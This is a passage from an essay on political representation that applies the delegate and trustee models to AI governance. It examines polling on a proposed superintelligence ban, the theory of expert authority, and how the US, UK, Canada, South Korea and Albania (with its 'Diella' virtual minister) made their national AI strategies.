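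On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), this made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

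The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal within a week of the announcement. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and 63 per cent among Republicans.

A delegate could take this as a clear instruction, but she should first check what the bill covers. Under the sponsors' summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI system is superintelligent if it matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Some models on sale in 2026 arguably meet that definition, but it is much less clear that any meets Bryson Gillette's. Common Dreams describes the target as programs that can surpass human cognition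 and resist attempts to shut them down, which is narrower still. Someone could want to ban such programs and be dismayed to find that the bill also covered the AI assistant she uses at work.

### How far the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours regulation, varied the alternatives to a ban in a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. The ban would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The mandatory standards would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks, such as AI that helps to make bioweapons or escapes human control. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

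| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Support for a ban was three times as high when the only alternative was no regulation. A campaigner could truthfully announce that 63 per cent of voters want to ban more powerful AI, and an opponent that 21 per cent do. Voters as a group ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, and all three results are consistent with that order. Similarly, the institute found that support for keeping data centres out of the local area fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was to allow them with AI safety rules rather than without.

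A delegate can learn more from a series of paired choices than from a single yes-or-no question. When a pollster asks whether people support the Sanders and Casar bill, each respondent has to guess what will happen if it fails. Some of the 68 per cent who supported it probably assumed the alternative was no regulation, and might have preferred a milder law if the pollster had offered one.

Smaller changes to the questions also matter. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a May Economist/YouGov poll in which 71 per cent said AI was moving too fast. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) had found only 57 per cent, but it offered "not sure" as an answer and 15 per cent chose it. Among those who gave an opinion, 67 per cent said too fast, which is close to AP-NORC's figure. Blue Rose's and YouGov's results differed much more on optimism. Blue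 Rose asked about "the future development" of AI and found 44 per cent optimistic and 41 per cent pessimistic. YouGov asked about AI's effects on society and found 25 per cent optimistic and 51 per cent pessimistic.

Some questions also sound more alike than they are. In March, 51 per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but someone delighted by the progress could have given that answer.

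Sponsors influence these numbers mainly through the questions they choose. In May 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was fighting a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Half of Republicans in its poll opposed the proposal. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 68 per cent of them opposed such a ban when the question gave the possible loss of online protections for children as a reason to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause "until safety is proven", a condition few people would want to oppose.

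Still, a sponsor's wishes don't reliably predict which way its poll will err. The poll for Bores's organisation found that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, well below the share that AP-NORC, which had no campaign to promote, found in the same month. The AI Policy Institute wants public oversight of superintelligence, yet it published the figures that most weaken the case for a ban. Together, the polls support a fairly confident conclusion that most Americans want AI to move more slowly, under binding rules. They support a ban mainly as an alternative to having no rules.

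### What legislators did

Cappelletti reported that the Sanders and Casar bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Congress had passed no federal AI law by 30 October, according to Mousicos. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

That alone doesn't show that Congress defied the public, since voters seem to prefer mandatory standards to a ban. The failure to pass any standards is harder to defend from the delegate's point of view. Only 8 per cent chose no regulation over mandatory standards, and even among Republicans 77 per cent chose the standards. Republican members also had to consider Trump, who opposed greater oversight. Andeweg and Thomassen count a legislator who follows her party as a delegate too, but one who takes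 instructions from the party instead of the people.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that 15 former ministers signed the letter and that the government called the bill the wrong approach. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but bills like this seldom become law without the government's help, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable.

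The British letter is weak evidence of a clash between politicians and the public. Peers have no constituents, and an MP can learn almost nothing about hers from American polls. The signatories also argued like trustees. They called superintelligence a threat to national and international security, which would be a reason to ban it even if most voters had never heard of it.

Legislators have sometimes followed the polls. On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws that Common Sense Media had campaigned against, though public opinion may not have been the reason, since state officials from both parties had also lobbied for its removal. Politicians have also moved quickly on data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61 per cent of adults opposed new ones in their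 area, up 12 points since a survey in February and March, and that New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes "stark reversals" by the governors of Pennsylvania and Illinois, both possible presidential candidates. Illinois, for example, withdrew its tax breaks for data centres. Voters can see a data centre near their homes and know whom to blame for it, which is seldom true of a new AI model.

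### How well legislators know and follow opinion

Few legislators think of themselves as delegates. In the Dutch surveys, the share never rose above about a fifth, though the last survey is now about 25 years old and each covered only about 130 to 140 members. Legislators who don't see themselves as delegates may still follow public opinion out of fear. Andeweg and Thomassen quote a comparison of American politicians to antelope in an open field, alert to the slightest sign of danger.

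Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated opinion in each American state on 39 policies. States were more likely to have a policy when more people wanted it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no influence independent of the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups. Critics answered that middle-income and rich Americans agree on about nine in ten of those questions, and that when they disagree the rich win only slightly more often. This dispute matters less to a delegate than it may seem, because if the middle class gets what it wants only when the rich want it too, its representatives are not acting as delegates, even when policy matches middle-class opinion.

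Part of the trouble is that politicians misjudge what their constituents want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron used surveys of 3,765 American politicians to show that those in both parties greatly overestimated their districts' support for conservative policies. Better information can help. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson polled New Mexico voters on a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. The legislators who received them were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

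National AI polls don't measure opinion in individual districts. AP-NORC's poll had 2,140 respondents, or about five for each of the 435 congressional districts. Statisticians can estimate district opinion by combining national surveys with census data, as Lax and Phillips did for states, but a member who wants a reliable answer on a particular bill would do better to pay for a local poll, which is a modest expense. Representatives can therefore find out what people think more often than their behaviour suggests.

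### When majorities contradict each other

A perfect poll would still leave a delegate with a problem that arises from the way opinions combine. Suppose that a legislature must decide whether to adopt an AI system in public services. All voters agree that it should do so only if the system is both safe enough and useful enough, but they disagree about whether it is:

| Voters | Safe enough? | Useful enough? | Adopt it? |
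|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes (two thirds)** | **Yes (two thirds)** | **No (two thirds)** |

Each voter's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. The majority holds that the system is safe enough, that it is useful enough, and that adoption requires nothing else, yet it also holds that the legislature should not adopt the system.

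The example does not depend on equal thirds. Suppose that 2 per cent of voters think the system is both safe enough and useful enough, 49 per cent think it is safe enough but not useful enough, and 49 per cent think the reverse. Then 51 per cent affirm each condition, while 98 per cent reject adoption. Changing the method of counting would not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all voters equally, settle each question by the same rule using only the answers to that question, and always produce a complete and consistent result.

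If the legislature holds a single vote on adoption, the delegate can vote no with a clear conscience, because two thirds of her constituents want her to. A trustee might reason differently. Two thirds of voters think the system is safe and two thirds think it is useful, and if voters are right more often than wrong on these questions, those majorities are some evidence that it is both. But a delegate's job is to do what her constituents want, rather than to use their answers as evidence of what is true.

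She will find it harder to explain herself. She can't say that her constituents consider the system unsafe or useless, because two thirds of them think it safe enough and two thirds think it useful enough. She can only say that two thirds of them object, though not all for the same reason.

She also cannot promise to follow the majority on every question. Suppose that an existing law requires the government to adopt any system that the legislature has certified as safe and useful. If the legislature votes on each certificate separately, a delegate who follows the majority both times will help to adopt a system that two thirds of her constituents reject. Whoever chooses the questions put to legislators or the public can therefore decide the outcome. A minister who wants the system would benefit from polls on its safety and its usefulness, and an opponent would benefit from a poll on whether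 to adopt it.

The delegate can find out which constituents hold which view and try to change the proposal. If she gets stronger safety checks added, some of the third who thought the system useful enough but not safe enough may support adoption, and she needs just over half of them for a majority. A poll only about adoption would not reveal this opportunity.

### Opinions people have not yet formed

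All of this assumes that people hold opinions before anyone asks. George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether they favoured repealing a fictitious 1975 Public Affairs Act, and about a third gave an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse interviewed the same Americans several times in the 1950s and found that many of their answers on policy changed between interviews, almost as if people were choosing at random.

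Public opinions on AI are probably of this sort. Few people have read a bill on superintelligence, and many hold views that are in tension. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey from March in which 66 per cent agreed that the development of AI needs to slow down and 76 per cent felt that people need to keep up with its advance. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 per cent agreed with both. These views are compatible, but a delegate would struggle to turn them into a vote on research funding.

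Voters may also get their opinions from the politicians who are supposed to follow them. Andeweg and Thomassen note that delegation requires voters to form their preferences independently of the political process. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz found that American voters often adopt the policy positions of politicians they already support. If Republican voters worry less than Democrats about the speed of AI because Trump has told them that slowing down would help China, a Republican legislator who follows her voters is partly following Trump.

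The delegate can reasonably reply that a population can hold a steady opinion even if many of its members do not, because random answers tend to cancel out across a large sample. The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 per cent the next summer. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, although the technology changed enormously over those three years. Other measures have moved more. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Even so, neither series looks like the product of random answers.

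Public opinion on AI seems stable only in its general wariness, but a delegate needs instructions on particular bills. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes that the public set the values and priorities and experts work out the technical implementation. Voters would then not have to judge the details of a safety test. But Rose concedes that few people agree on what to prioritise, and many technical choices contain a value judgment. An expert can estimate that a model has a 1 per cent chance of helping someone cause a disaster, but whether that is safe enough depends on how much risk people are willing to accept in return for the benefits.

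If constituents have no opinion, a delegate has nothing to follow. She might abstain, or vote to delay until they have had time to form an opinion, perhaps in a citizens' assembly. But while the legislature waits, companies continue to build and release models, so delay leaves the decision to them.

### One vote for every issue

Elections are a poor way to give instructions about AI, because each voter has one vote to cover everything she cares about. She may want a pause on AI and lower taxes, and find that no candidate offers both. In the poll for Bores's organisation, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either party. A winning candidate who claims a mandate for her AI policy is probably mistaken.

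A delegate can answer that this is a reason to consult voters between elections. If she commissions a poll of her district before each important AI vote and publishes the questions with the results, people who elected her for her tax policy will still have a say on AI. But her vote may then depend on why she follows public opinion. Suppose 64 per cent of her district want AI to slow down, but only 3 per cent would change their vote over it. Another 5 per cent work in the district's data centres and would vote against anyone who threatened their jobs. She will side with the 64 per cent if she follows opinion because she thinks people have a right to decide, but with the 5 per cent if she does so to keep her seat.

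The data-centre workers could fairly complain about the first of these choices, because they have more at stake than their neighbours and an ordinary poll gives their answers no extra weight. A delegate could also ask people how strongly they feel, but then she has to decide how many mildly worried constituents should outweigh one who expects to lose her job, which no poll can settle.

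## Deciding for the public's good: trustees and national AI strategies

A trustee would decide for herself, without a poll, how to weigh the data-centre workers' jobs against their neighbours' worries, and would vote for whatever she thought best for everyone. She argues that a good decision about transformative AI depends on facts about computer security, labour markets and military power that most people have no time to learn. Some people have learned these facts, and others can identify those people. If these experts will also use their knowledge for the common good, she concludes, they may decide for everyone else.

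Most countries already accept this reasoning for some decisions. Central bankers set interest rates and medicines regulators decide which drugs pharmacies may sell, and few people want a referendum on either. The trustee can add that even polls on AI rely on experts, since Bryson Gillette had to tell voters what superintelligence meant before asking whether they wanted it. A population has so much to lose from an ignorant decision that someone who cares about its interests may have to go against its opinions.

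### Choosing among the experts

Medicines regulators can look at the results of clinical trials, and they mostly agree on how to read them. AI specialists have nothing comparable for a transition that has not happened yet. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the innovation ministry (ISED) published in June 2026, traces today's systems to the ideas of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, the "three so-called godfathers of AI". Hinton and Bengio have warned for years that people could lose control of AI and die out as a result. Sutton thinks such fears are overblown, and has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. A minister who wanted to defer to these experts would therefore have to choose between them.

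More discussion may not lead the experts to agree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists and forecasters with excellent records debate the dangers of the century for months. After they had read each other's arguments, the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median forecaster's 0.38 per cent. Both groups might give different numbers today, because AI has improved enormously since then.

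In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a layperson choosing between rival experts could compare their arguments, credentials, support among other experts, interests and track records. He put most hope in track records, because someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether an eclipse came when an astronomer said it would. Nobody has a track record of predicting transitions on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Some people have a good record of predicting how fast AI models would improve, which is some useful evidence, but it does not show that they know how a parliament should respond.

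The trustee can reply that experts who disagree about extinction agree about many other things, such as the need to stop thieves from copying the most capable models. She can also act without knowing who is right, as a homeowner buys insurance without knowing whether there will be a fire. These are good replies, but they don't settle how much a country should give up to avoid a 3 per cent risk, or a 0.38 per cent one. That is not a technical question, and whoever picks the panel of experts will strongly influence the answer.

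### What the experts stand to gain

Trusteeship also depends on experts using their knowledge for everyone's benefit, although many of them have money or careers at stake. A personal stake does not always distort judgment. Just as a pilot shares her passengers' interest in landing safely, the head of an AI company shares the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would kill her own family. But their interests differ over who profits, who loses a job, and how much danger is worth accepting to stay ahead of a competitor. Her views on preventing a disaster may therefore deserve more trust than her views on taxing AI companies.

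Officials have interests too, even when they own no shares. Those in a ministry charged with increasing growth will notice the growth that AI may bring more easily than the harm to people they seldom meet. Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a group of the best-informed people may share biases nobody has identified yet, and that these biases could do more harm than the group's knowledge does good. AI specialists, for example, tend to be well paid and to live in a few cities, and it's hard to know in advance what they would overlook.

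### Estlund's objection and Raz's answer

Even if the experts agreed and had no interests of their own, Estlund would deny that they may rule. He grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others which these are. But he rejects the step from knowledge to authority, asking "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls it the expert/boss fallacy.

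Estlund's reason is that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among them, and reasonable people can always doubt a proposed list of the wise. Admirers of Hinton and of Sutton, for example, would draw up very different lists. Democracy does not need such a list, but Estlund does require it to make better decisions than chance, because otherwise his argument would also support deciding by coin flip.

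In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to have important decisions imposed on them by incompetent deciders, just as a defendant has a right not to be imprisoned because a jury slept through the evidence. If most voters know almost nothing about AI, this is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a majority vote settles the matter. But Brennan's principle only disqualifies incompetent deciders and does not show who should replace them. When a jury has slept through a trial, the court calls another jury instead of asking the best-informed person in the gallery for a verdict.

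Rehfeld argues in *Democratic Lawmaking and Political Representation* that the dispute between trustees and delegates comes down to an older conflict between democratic authority and justice, over whether to do what ought to be done when the people affected do not approve. Anyone with power faces this conflict, not only legislators. A minister or chief executive who overrides the public for its own good therefore needs the same kind of justification as a member of parliament.

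An elected trustee can answer Estlund's objection in a way that an expert cannot, because the voters gave her authority. Her knowledge helps explain why she should use her own judgment within that authority, but it does not create the authority.

Raz gives knowledge a larger role in justifying authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he bases authority on how well it helps people act on their own reasons. A householder who wants to avoid a house fire will do better to follow the wiring code than her own ideas about cables. The code must rest on reasons that already apply to her, such as her wish to stay alive. It also replaces her own weighing of those reasons, since she would lose the benefit if she reconsidered each rule.

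Authority of this kind can bind some people and not others. The wiring code, for example, may bind the householder but not an engineer who knows more than the people who wrote it. Raz also held that the argument fails wherever it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly, as when they choose whom to marry.

Raz's view does support experts on some narrow questions. If a government's security agency knows best how to protect AI models from theft, companies that want to protect their models should follow its rules. The philosopher Stephen Darwall would object that even this expertise doesn't give the agency a right to be obeyed, just as a financial adviser has no right to an investor's obedience even if obeying would make her rich.

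Raz's account can justify letting experts write safety standards, but not letting them decide whether a population will live with transformative AI. While the experts disagree about adoption, nobody can show that people would do better by following any of them. People's reasons also differ. A surgeon close to retirement may have good reason to want faster medical research almost regardless of the consequences, while a translator aged 25 may have good reason to want a slower pace. A single national decision has to compromise between them, and Raz's test gives no way to tell which compromise would be fair. A company that releases a model also needs a different justification, because it gives nobody a directive to follow.

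### What separates a trustee from a ruler

Even if a trustee's authority comes from somewhere else, such as an election, she must use it as a trustee should. She owes people consultation and an explanation of her decisions, which a ruler may offer only when she chooses. The law requires people who manage property for others to be loyal and careful, avoid hidden conflicts and account for what they did. These requirements suggest four duties that also fit political decisions.

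Loyalty means using the power for the whole population, not for oneself, a party or an industry. Competence means having or acquiring the relevant knowledge, which for AI includes knowledge of how ordinary people work and live. Disclosing interests lets others judge whether a trustee is likely to be loyal. Property law usually forbids a trustee to act where she has a conflict of interest unless the beneficiaries give fully informed consent. Millions of people cannot each give such consent, so they have to rely largely on public disclosure instead. The last duty is to give reasons, including to those who objected.

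A national AI strategy is a good place to look for these duties because it records how a government wants AI to change the country.

### Washington and London

Three days after his inauguration in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. The order also set the plan's aim, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *America's AI Action Plan* came out on 23 July under the names of Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. It recommended more than 90 actions, including faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI.

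The White House had asked for comments in February and received 10,068 by mid-March. When an American agency makes a binding rule, the law requires it to answer the significant comments it receives. This requirement does not apply to a request for information. The plan does not explain how the comments influenced it. For example, many writers and artists had asked the government to protect their copyright from AI companies, but the plan does not discuss copyright.

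Congress did not vote on the plan, but the Senate had almost unanimously rejected a ban on state AI laws, which was close to part of it. Three weeks after that vote, the plan recommended steering federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A trustee may disagree with a legislature, but here the executive kept pursuing by other means what senators had rejected.

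*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held hundreds of technology investments, many in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers, which it published. The published waivers count as disclosure, but they did not remove the conflict.

A later president could withdraw the plan in a day, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI. Closing the data centres built in the meantime would be much harder, and nobody can take back the American models that people abroad have already downloaded.

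Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, was the main author of Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The new Labour government asked him to write it in July 2024, published it on 13 January 2025, and announced that it would take forward all 50 of its recommendations. Clifford had spoken to companies, researchers and other groups, but the government held no open public consultation on the plan and the House of Commons did not vote on it. He had also co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in start-ups. His role there was well known and was probably one reason ministers chose him.

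Clifford's plan included a proposal to make it easier for AI developers to mine copyrighted works. The government ran a consultation on this subject, which drew about 11,500 responses. In the online survey, only 3 per cent supported ministers' preferred option, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had one. The respondents were self-selected, and writers and musicians had an obvious reason to reply. Still, they led ministers to reconsider one recommendation, and nobody had a comparable chance to question the other 49.

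By January 2026 the government counted 38 of the 50 actions as complete. It had moved more slowly on safety. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised both to clear planning obstacles to data centres and to bring in binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models. More than two years after the election, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, was still calling for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee concluded that the government had focused on the benefits of growth, although the government had also taken important steps on national security. The committee's inquiry took more than a year, with over 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. Trustees claim to offer this sort of deliberation, but the inquiry began six months after the government had adopted the plan.

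### Canada's thirty-day sprint

Canada's government asked the public before it wrote its strategy. Between 1 and 31 October 2025, more than 11,300 people and organisations answered an online questionnaire, the largest consultation in the history of the innovation ministry (ISED), according to its *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). Evan Solomon, the AI minister, also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who delivered 32 reports.

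The respondents were unrepresentative of Canada's population. Of the 1,860 who named their sector, 645 worked in information technology and 36 in retail. Only 120 of the 3,146 who gave their age were under 25, although people of that age will live with the results longest. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa notes that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and that critics also faulted the task force for including nobody from Canada's Black communities.

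The ministry asked how to "accelerate the safe adoption of AI", which left little room for respondents who wanted less of it. Many said so anyway, and the official summary records strong scepticism about generative AI, warnings of an AI bubble, and a general wish for a cautious approach.

Officials used AI models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort more than 64,600 answers, and human reviewers checked the results. All four companies have a stake in Canadian AI policy. Cohere is one of the Canadian companies that the strategy holds up as examples, and its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, sat on the task force. There is no sign that the models slanted the results, but a table showing how many people held each view would have let outsiders check. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that the summary cites little of its data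 or method. For example, readers can't tell how many respondents "strongly emphasized" attracting talent.

More than 160 organisations and experts had already protested in an open letter in October, and in January 2026 some of them opened a rival People's Consultation on AI. ICLMG, a civil liberties coalition, complains in *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026) that industry dominated the task force and that the official questions put economic benefits ahead of harms. The organisers asked whether Canada should adopt AI as well as how. They gave people two months to respond, later extended the deadline, and supplied guides for local discussions.

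The People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) describes proposals to tax companies that benefit from AI and to assess public-sector systems for their effects on human rights. The organisers sent the submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March, with copies to several parliamentary committees, according to their covering letter (People's Consultation on AI, 2026). Some submissions came from whole groups, so more than 65 people took part. Even so, the consultation attracted far fewer replies than the one it criticised, although it was better designed and gave people more time, probably because the government was not running it and had not promised to listen.

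Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) reports that the strategy appeared on 4 June, with more than C$2 billion in spending. In his introduction, Solomon justifies it as a delegate would, calling it "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach" that Canadians had asked for. This justification is doubtful, because the strategy reports that 34 per cent of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36 per cent think it harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. It then aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034.

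Elsewhere in the strategy, the government acts more like a trustee. It treats low trust and low literacy as "the binding constraints" on adoption, and public scepticism as something to overcome with training and safeguards. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think twice* objects that the government acknowledges the scepticism and then assumes, largely without evidence, that AI will change society for the better. People who understand AI better may trust it more, as the government believes, but a trustee who attributes every objection to a lack of education will never find out when an objection is correct.

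Parliament did not vote on the strategy. An earlier AI bill died when the government ended the parliamentary session at the start of 2025, and in the new strategy the government promises further laws. *New federal AI strategy looks to close ‘adoption gap,’ build public trust* (Karadeglija, 2026) mentions laws on chatbot safety and on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set what each customer pays. Opposition Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026).

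The strategy promised to train more than 3,000 teachers. Three months later, in September, when Solomon launched a C$13 million literacy programme, the target was more than 50,000 school educators, as Friesen (2026) reports in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*. The government could not so easily undo the strategy's main target once most Canadian businesses had reorganised their work around AI.

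### A vote in South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, before the executive wrote its plan. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted in favour. The act requires the science minister to draw up an AI plan every three years, gives a presidential committee a legal basis, and sets rules for high-impact systems. It took effect on 22 January 2026, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

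President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, chairs the committee. He recruited his science minister from LG's AI research arm and his senior AI adviser from Naver, the country's largest internet company. Both men knew the subject very well and came from companies that hoped to benefit from the policy. South Korean law requires ministers and senior presidential aides to publish their assets, so the public can see at least part of what they stand to gain.

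The committee published a draft action plan in December 2025 and took comments for about three weeks, even less time than Canada had allowed, so the Assembly's vote did not lead to a longer public debate. Members had voted before anyone knew who would be president or what the plan would contain. They authorized an office to make a strategy and set some limits on it, but did not approve the strategy itself. That is still more than the American, British or Canadian legislatures did. In October 2025 the government and several Korean companies arranged to buy more than 260,000 AI chips from Nvidia. The Assembly can amend the act at any time, but it would struggle to reverse these purchases.

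### Albania's AI minister

All these governments left the decisions to people. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Rama said that it would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). In the trustee's terms, Rama was offering perfect loyalty, which is attractive because software has no relatives to favour and no bank account to receive bribes.

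But whose interests a system serves depends on the people who build and run it. Channels TV reported that the opposition leader Sali Berisha, whom prosecutors have accused of corruption, asked, "Who will control Diella?" The German broadcaster DW found that the government had given no details of the system's training data, code or human supervision. According to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, which relays work by the investigative network of that name, the state agency that created Diella is itself under investigation over rigged tenders. BiEPAG (2025), a group of policy analysts in the Balkans, warned that without an independent watchdog the system could hide corruption instead of ending it.

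A legal trustee may hire an accountant, but she remains responsible for the accounts. Locke argued similarly that a legislature could not hand over its power to make laws, because the people had only delegated it. On this view, an executive may use an AI system but may not give it public authority. Albanian President Bajram Begaj's decree was ambiguous about whether it gave Diella such authority, since it made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for a virtual minister. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* describes how Rama therefore had to give up some of his own speaking time for Diella to address parliament.

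Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of two decrees, and on 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges refused. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the court's statement, in which the court declared that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. The court then held that it could not review the decrees under any of the provisions it considered. It reasoned that the wording affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, that the members who sued were not a party to any conflict between branches of government, and that there was no appointment to examine because Diella was not a constitutional office-holder.

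The full judgment, published on 9 November, describes Diella as an AI platform, not an official (JavaNews, *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI*, 2026). *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (Aleksi, 2026) adds that the platform has no legal personality and performs no public functions, and that the prime minister had the power to create it. Eight days later Diella, still with the title of virtual minister, presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video (JavaNews, *Më pak burokraci*, 2026).

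Legally, an Albanian executive cannot hand public authority to a system, and Rama answers for whatever this one does. But if an official signs every tender decision the software recommends, the software in effect decides, even though she formally holds the authority. To be accountable, she would have to understand the recommendations well enough to reject some of them, and outsiders would need to know how often she does. The government could repeal the decrees at any time, but it could not easily cancel the contracts it had signed while they were in force.

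### How the five cases compare

The scores below are judgments about how each decision was made, not about whether the policy will turn out well. Loyalty is the hardest to score because a government that wants growth for everyone and one that wants to please the AI industry could publish much the same document.

| Case | Loyalty | Competence | Disclosure of interests | Giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
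| United States | Fair: public aims, but national dominance comes first | Fair: strong on technology, weaker on those affected | Fair: published waivers, conflict remained | Weak: no answer to the comments |
| United Kingdom | Fair: growth measures moved faster than promised regulation | Fair: expert author, no open consultation on the plan | Fair: author's business was well known | Fair: published a response to the recommendations |
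| Canada | Fair: broad aims, adoption assumed | Fair: 28 experts, with gaps in who they were | Fair: members and employers known | Fair: long explanation, but no count of views |
| South Korea | Fair: legal limits, strong industrial aims | Strong: leading specialists in office | Strong: officials must publish assets | Fair: published draft, short time for comments |
| Albania | Weak: no independent check on the system | Weak: no public evidence of how well it works | Weak: no details of code or supervision | Weak: promises in place of evidence |

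None of the five does well on every duty, and the table leaves out authorization, which a trustee needs before the duties arise. The American, British and Canadian governments could claim authorization from an election. Trump's party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order. Albania's parliament approved a government programme after Diella's appointment, but nobody had asked voters whether they wanted a virtual minister. Only South Korea's plan was backed by a specific law.

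The United Nations Development Programme's guide *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence* argues that parliaments have the mandate to make laws on AI and to hold governments to account for it. Ministers can reasonably reply that a strategy is a statement of intentions, that parliament will vote on the money and laws it requires, and that a government that had to win a debate before making any plan would be too slow for AI. That argument works well for a training programme but badly for measures that need no new law and are hard to reverse, such as chip exports or a deal to build data centres, because parliament may get no vote until it is too late to refuse.

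Trustees have their own reason to want a legislative vote on a national AI strategy. Burke defended using his own judgment on the grounds that other members would test it in debate, and ministers skip that debate when they write a strategy in private and announce it at a press conference. Where the government controls the legislature, the vote would often be a formality, but ministers would have to answer questions first. In Canada, a committee could start with the adoption target, asking why the government chose 60 per cent, what it expects to happen to the people who now do the work, and what evidence would persuade it to stop at 30.

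## Electing people for their convictions: gyroscopic representation

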